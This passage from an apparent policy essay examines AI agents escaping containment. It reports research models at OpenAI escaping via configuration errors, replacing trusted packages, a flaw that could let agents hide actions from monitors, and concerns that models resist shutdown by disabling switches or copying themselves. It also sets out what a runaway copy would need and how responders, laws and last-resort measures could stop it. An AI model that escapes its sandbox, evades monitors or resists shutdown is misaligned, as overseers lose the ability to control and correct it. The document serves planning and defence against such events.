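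About three weeks later, on 20 September, another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI's monitor detected it, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. OpenAI said it contained the incident, and it paused training of its most capable models. TechSpot links the pause to this escape, while Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* links it to agents that had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. OpenAI's dates support TechSpot's explanation. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, so the pause began on 20 September, the day of the escape.

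OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. It tested the safeguards by having teams of AI agents try to escape. The agents found previously unknown flaws and configuration mistakes, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the problems, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and barred the models from internet access. The escape test was much better than replaying the September incident, but it carried a risk that the US agencies later warned about in their guidance. They recommend using AI systems to attack controls only where actions outside the test's limits could not harm critical systems.

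The evidence since the restart is mixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published on 22 October. In November, OpenAI disclosed the case of the unused email scripts. The company expects to need more pauses as new problems appear.

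Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. According to Exame, it also temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) that the company is delaying the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen safeguards. He stresses that no incident caused the delay. Smaller research projects continue, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January.

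A planned delay like this is less disruptive than an emergency pause because staff can arrange other work in advance. Anthropic has already moved dozens of engineers to safety, security and compliance. But both companies judge for themselves whether they have met their conditions, and outsiders can't easily check whether a company is "confident" or "satisfied". A stricter condition would specify in advance which tests the system must pass and who outside the company will confirm the result.

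### What would prove that containment worked

An operator that says it has contained an agent should be able to show four things. The first is that it has found every copy of the model. OpenAI's experience suggests that this is hard even inside one company. Staff reported on 23 July that all workloads using the internal model's family were shut down, and OpenAI locked the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the model at issue and its derivatives. On 29 July it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic. Investigators therefore can't rely on a list of known runs and need to search storage and computing records for unlisted copies. Control Room now checks continuously for models running outside it, which should help, though copies on other people's machines are a separate problem.

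Next, the operator must replace every credential the agent could have reached, including the keys used to create other credentials. Revoking only those the agent is known to have used would leave any it was saving for later still valid. The operator should also try the old credentials to confirm that they no longer work.

An operator rebuilding its systems has to get clean copies of its software from somewhere the agent could not reach, and should check them against fingerprints recorded before the incident. In July, agents replaced a trusted piece of software in OpenAI's package store with their own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran it, but an operator that rebuilt its machines from such a store could reinstall the attacker's software.

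Finally, independent monitors must detect no further activity. A log showing no activity is poor evidence if the agent could have disabled the logging, and METR and Redwood's findings show that this was possible at OpenAI. In a conclusion quoted by The Tribune, the company said only that its testers did not find an easy way for agents to get online without the monitors detecting it, so a harder way may exist. Better evidence would come from a network provider or the companies the agent had attacked, because the agent could not edit their records from inside the operator's systems.

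Operators can also set traps called canaries, as the US agencies recommend. One example is a fake password that does nothing except raise an alarm when someone uses it. An attempt to use a canary, or a stolen credential that no longer works, would suggest that something is still active. Operators have to judge how long to keep watching. Agents returned within a day of OpenAI's restart in July, but the next known escape from its training environment came more than three weeks after the August restart and involved a different weakness.

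## Responding when a system runs beyond its operator's reach

An operator can switch off a stray agent only if the operator controls the machines running it. The well-documented incidents of 2025 and 2026 include no confirmed case of an AI system that kept running after every operator had lost the ability to stop it. Even in the Hugging Face intrusion, the weights stayed on OpenAI's computers. Advice for responding to such a case therefore comes from theory, tabletop exercises and comparisons with other emergencies, and nobody has tried most of it on a real system.

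The lack of a known case is only limited evidence that none has occurred. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, quoted by The Indian Express, believed that the July intrusion was unprecedented but said he couldn't be sure, because companies report such incidents voluntarily. METR's review also covered only part of the intrusion. On the other hand, a copy that keeps running uses somebody's hardware and usually somebody's money, and both tend to leave records.

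### What a runaway copy would need

A large model can't run on a typical home computer. One with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and runs at a useful speed only on a server with several specialised chips. Such a server draws roughly 10 kilowatts, about as much as four electric ovens, so nobody would notice it from a data centre's electricity bill. Copying the weights takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, or more than nine days if the host limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed.

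Each of these needs gives somebody a way to intervene:

| Need | Who controls it | What they can do | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Cloud companies and other owners of servers | Suspend the account or switch off the machine | The system may have other machines, including some whose owners don't know |
| Electricity | The building's owner or the grid operator | Cut power to a room, a building or a district | Backup generators start, and other users lose power too |
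| Network access | The host and telecoms companies | Slow or block outgoing traffic | Copies that have already left are unaffected |
| Money | Banks and payment companies | Freeze accounts and trace payments | Stolen accounts and hacked machines cost the system nothing |
| Human help | Anyone it pays, persuades or deceives | Refuse, or report the contact | People may not realise that they are dealing with an AI system |

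Gruetzemacher has a similar list of what he calls survival dependencies: data centres, networks, power, robots and factories. He argues that a system needs all five to function worldwide, though some may be enough to survive in one region. Robots and factories matter mainly to a system that has to last without people, because chips fail and need replacing. His list leaves out money and human help, which a newly escaped system would probably need much sooner than a factory.

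Computing power looks like the best place to intervene because so few companies own suitable servers, but responders need to know where the chips are, and governments already struggle to track them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, helped provide restricted chips to China. If investigators are still arguing over where a known company's chips went, a list of servers to check in an emergency will have gaps.

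### Whether cutting infrastructure works

Gruetzemacher's plan for extreme cases starts with containment, in which responders switch off the infrastructure the system runs on without trying to destroy the system. In the next step, threat neutralisation, they find and remove whatever has survived before restoring the infrastructure, because a remaining copy could otherwise start again as soon as the network came back. The plan also calls for resilience, which means preparing in advance so that both steps are possible and society can withstand them.

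He sorts containment into three classes by how much disruption it causes. Class 0 affects at most a single facility. Class 1 restricts shared infrastructure, such as a cloud region or part of a national network. Class 2 shuts down power and production on a large scale, which he expects would disrupt medical, food and water supplies for billions of people.

Cutting power to a machine stops any program running on it. How much this helps depends on how many machines there are and how quickly responders reach them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt to cut off a copy works 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Responders facing three copies would have an 86 per cent chance of stopping them all. If the copies double in number every 12 hours and responders need two days to act, the three copies become 48, and the chance drops to about 9 per cent.

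Gruetzemacher would accept some survivors at this stage if they can't do anything. But a survivor with a working connection can spread again, so responders in the second case would also have to restrict the network around it, and the incident would go from Class 0 to Class 1. He expects this change to be abrupt, because a system that has spread beyond one data centre is unlikely to have stopped at two or three. He uses the term "self-exfiltration window" for the short period when a capable system has got out but still depends on a few identifiable machines.

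His proposed trigger for stronger measures doesn't suit that window. He writes that responders would ideally move up a class when the damage to society exceeds a threshold, set at roughly the harm that the stronger measures would cause. But a system that has just escaped may not have caused any damage yet. If responders wait for the threshold, they may act only once there are too many copies to cut off individually. The damage they expect if they do nothing is a better guide, although it is much harder to estimate.

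The more drastic classes also need better evidence. Class 2 requires "extremely high-confidence verification", which Gruetzemacher concedes may be impossible to get quickly. The claim that cutting infrastructure can contain a runaway system is therefore more convincing for early, local cases than for the ones he most wants to prevent.

Neutralisation is harder still if the system is working against the responders. It might leave inactive copies behind and restart when restrictions ease. In one of his examples, the weights are spread across ordinary people's devices, but he acknowledges that a model running this way would be very slow, so a forgotten server is probably the greater danger. The surest remedy he offers is to leave some networks disconnected indefinitely or replace the hardware, and he doubts anyone would choose this unless the damage was already close to existential.

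To improve resilience, Gruetzemacher suggests controls that software cannot bypass. For example, people would still be able to shut down large power plants manually, and robots would stop working unless people regularly renewed their authorisation. He also wants secure supplies of food and medicine, partly because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know the public can survive it. The supplies are easier to justify than the technical controls because they would also help in many other disasters. The technical controls have little effect if other countries don't adopt them, and Gruetzemacher lists not discussing international coordination as a major limitation of his work.

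### Measures of last resort

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper by Vermeer (2025), examines three options the United States could use alone and at short notice if a hostile system had already spread around the world. It finds serious problems with all three.

The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each pulse exceeds three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The detonations would also have to be spaced out in time to let the atmosphere recover.

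It is very uncertain whether this would stop the system. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the strength of the pulse inside to about a tenth, and large data centres may have similar protection. Power lines are more exposed, so people could lose electricity while some computers kept running on backup power. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable.

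Shutting down the internet would kill fewer people directly, but it would disrupt finance, public safety and infrastructure control, and it might not stop the system either. One approach is to stop routing traffic between large networks, which would require control of nearly all the main backbone companies, many of them outside the United States. Another is to disable the central servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, and nine are based in the United States. But stored copies of the servers' data would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.

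Physically disconnecting the internet is even less practical, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 undersea cables, as well as private links and satellites. Closing the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. That could slow a system's spread, but it wouldn't remove copies already running, and people would have to organise the rest of the response without the internet.

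The third option is to release other AI tools, either to use up the computing power that the hostile system needs or to hunt it down. This would spare most infrastructure, but nobody has built tools for this purpose, and they could get out of control themselves. Gruetzemacher adds that a hunting program would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target.

Vermeer describes his analysis as preliminary, and better options may exist. He excluded local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which he considers better whenever responders can identify a specific target. The damage from the global options is much more certain than the benefit. He therefore gives priority to preventing such a spread and to agreeing plans with other countries before a crisis.

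### Preparation and rehearsal

RAND's July 2025 study of emergency preparedness found that little of this planning existed. In it, Somani and colleagues assessed how developers and governments detect, escalate and contain a loss of control. As a policy study, it can identify missing arrangements but can't show how well any particular response would work.

They found no consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs are best. Detection relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited checking by outsiders. Ordinary security tools such as firewalls were essential but might not be enough. Containment could also fail if a system gained control of significant resources before anyone detected it, which is another reason to act within Gruetzemacher's window.

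They recommend that developers write escalation procedures, rehearse them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Governments should agree with developers on a definition and detection criteria, track computing resources, consider compulsory reporting and help protect weights from theft. Since then, US agencies have published a definition and OpenAI has built a faster shutdown system. But OpenAI's system can't stop a copy on somebody else's server, so tracking computing resources matters more in that case.

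RAND has also run exercises on how the US government might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four two-hour exercises, beginning in spring 2025, in which participants played the president's senior security advisers. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

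Participants had the most difficulty with attribution, because the responses to different culprits were incompatible. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for further conflict around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI system had done it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They identified steps that made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

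Participants also thought the US government had little ability to shut down the affected machines. It would need help from the companies that made and operated them, including some abroad, and it had no list of what to disconnect first. In all four exercises, participants wanted a back channel to China on rogue AI. The United States announced a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026. Participants in one exercise pointed out that the agents might also have compromised ordinary communications, so officials would need another way to reach everyone.

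The exercises are useful evidence of which decisions officials would find hard, but weak evidence of whether a response would work, because in the second round the organisers simply told participants who was responsible, and no company had to shut anything down. The scenario also began so late that many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. A better test of early containment would be to hide a harmless, marked program on rented servers in several countries and measure how long real providers took to find and isolate it.

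### Copies on servers in three countries

Suppose that in February 2027 a security researcher reports finding copies of an American company's unreleased model on rented servers in Virginia, Germany and a third country that has no cybercrime agreement with the other two. The German server belongs to a cloud company whose European headquarters is in Ireland.

Confirming the report takes at least two parties, since each provider has only the files on its server and the developer has only the original weights. The developer can send each provider a digital fingerprint of the weights to check against those files, which reveals nothing about the model. If somebody has retrained the copy even slightly, the fingerprints won't match, and an expert will have to compare the weights themselves or the model's answers. If the customer has encrypted the files, the provider may also be unable to read them.

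A match doesn't show whether the model copied itself or a person stole it. The developer's access records may later show which happened. The responders' first steps are the same in both cases, but a thief may have another copy offline, which no network measure can reach.

Suspending a server needs little proof, but responders also have to find somebody with the authority to act at each site:

| Server | Fastest route | Who could compel the provider | What could defeat the response |
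|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | The provider suspends the account under its own terms | A court; it is unclear which federal agency could order it directly | The provider sees a paying customer who has broken no obvious rule, and waits for a court order |
| Germany | The same | German police or courts for the machine; an Irish regulator for the company's cybersecurity duties | Each country's authorities assume that the other's are dealing with it |
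| Third country | The same | Only that country's authorities | Nobody answers, or the government wants to keep the model |

Delays between providers can do as much damage as a refusal. If the provider in Virginia acts after six hours and the other two after 60, the remaining copies have another 54 hours to spread. At one gigabit per second, each could send out its weights about 24 times in that time, if it had somewhere to send them. A provider that acts alone might even make things worse by alerting the other copies.

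All three providers would do better to start by slowing outgoing traffic, which is easy to undo and gives responders days to act. They could then preserve the machines' contents and all suspend the machines at the same moment. Waiting for the slowest provider is also risky, so the responders should set a deadline after which the others go ahead. The responders should also use the customers' payment details to look for accounts with other providers, since the researcher may have missed a fourth copy.

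Formal requests between governments can take months. Countries that have joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime maintain 24-hour contact points, but these exist mainly to preserve evidence and support investigations, which doesn't stop a server from running. In the third country, the responders would have to rely on the provider's goodwill or on diplomacy. If both failed, the remaining option would be for other networks to block traffic to and from the server, but they could do so only on connections they control.

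### Powers to order a shutdown

Existing laws don't fit this scenario well. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply. The Commission could use this power to take a product away from European customers, but not to give orders to whoever owns the server in Germany.

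EU cybersecurity law covers cloud companies, and regulators can give them binding instructions to prevent or remedy an incident. But the law defines an incident as something that compromises data or services, and a copy that pays for its server and doesn't interfere with other customers arguably doesn't do that. In the United States, a 1934 law lets the president close communications facilities after proclaiming a state or threat of war, but it is doubtful that this covers a rented server.

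The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require some companies to maintain the ability to stop an AI system from running, cut off its users and shut it down completely. It would apply to companies that offer others a system trained with more than $100 million worth of computing and that earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year.

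The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these abilities after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. An incident would qualify if the system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from a monitor or gained unauthorised access to its own weights, even if no one was hurt. The company would have to act as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and records, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then verify. A company that defied an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day.

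Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would not get direct access to developers' servers or a universal switch. It also says the power covers systems that merely pose a risk of catastrophic harm, but the Act's text requires the Secretary to find that an incident has happened before using that power. A credible risk is relevant only to the department's rules on what companies must be able to do.

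The bill would achieve little in the three-country scenario. The developer doesn't offer the unreleased model to anyone, so the bill wouldn't cover it. Even if it did, the order would go to the developer, which can't reach the servers. Renting out servers would not by itself bring a company under the bill. The department could widen the definitions of covered companies and systems through its rules, but that would take time.

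The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion either, because it excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the intrusion began in a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Lawyers could argue that the exclusion ends once an agent leaves the controlled environment, but the text doesn't settle this. The draft on the sponsor's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, which may explain the poor fit, although news reports present the bill as a reaction to the intrusion.

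Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. On 26 November, it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January; otherwise he would have to reintroduce it. Its prospects might be better then, since he will chair the House Democrats' caucus and his party will have majorities in both chambers. But Lau and colleagues note that it is still unclear what the new Congress will do about AI.

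### The dispute over such powers

The best argument for a shutdown power is that a runaway system mostly endangers people who are not its developer's customers or shareholders. A company that would lose revenue by shutting down the system may wait too long to do it. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu adds that no law currently guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful models. A legal order could also help a company that is willing to act but might otherwise worry about breaking its contracts with customers.

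Opponents can reasonably worry about abuse. The bill's definition of loss of control includes a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which on a literal reading covers a sales chatbot that gives away discounts. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary then has five days to reply, while the order stays in force. The Secretary could therefore keep a company's product offline for a week before anyone reviewed the decision, and would also be the one reviewing it.

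The company can also go to a federal appeals court, the order must be proportionate, and the Secretary must report to Congress. These are real limits, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and no date on which an order expires. Lawmakers could make each order lapse after a few days unless a court extends it. The government could still act quickly but would have to defend its evidence soon afterwards.

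A short expiry date would also limit the harm from false alarms, which the bill does little to address. The bill provides no compensation for customers if an order is mistaken. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of how businesses that depend on a model would keep operating. The bill directs the department to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but it does not require customers, such as hospitals or power companies, to have a fallback ready.

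Semafor raises a different difficulty, that a model may resist the switch by disabling it, hiding its motives or copying itself elsewhere. Shutdown experiments support part of this concern. But it is a reason to put the switch out of the model's reach and test it often, not to go without one. A working switch is also most useful before a copy escapes, because afterwards it stops only the copies the company still runs.

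No national law can fully answer the objection that copies may be running abroad. If the United States added cloud companies to the bill, an order could cover servers in other countries, because American companies own many data centres there. It wouldn't bind foreign companies, and other governments might resent Washington switching off servers on their territory. For models that anyone can download, an order to the developer would have no effect on copies already in use. Some of those copies do valuable work, including the one that Hugging Face ran on its own machines to investigate the July break-in.
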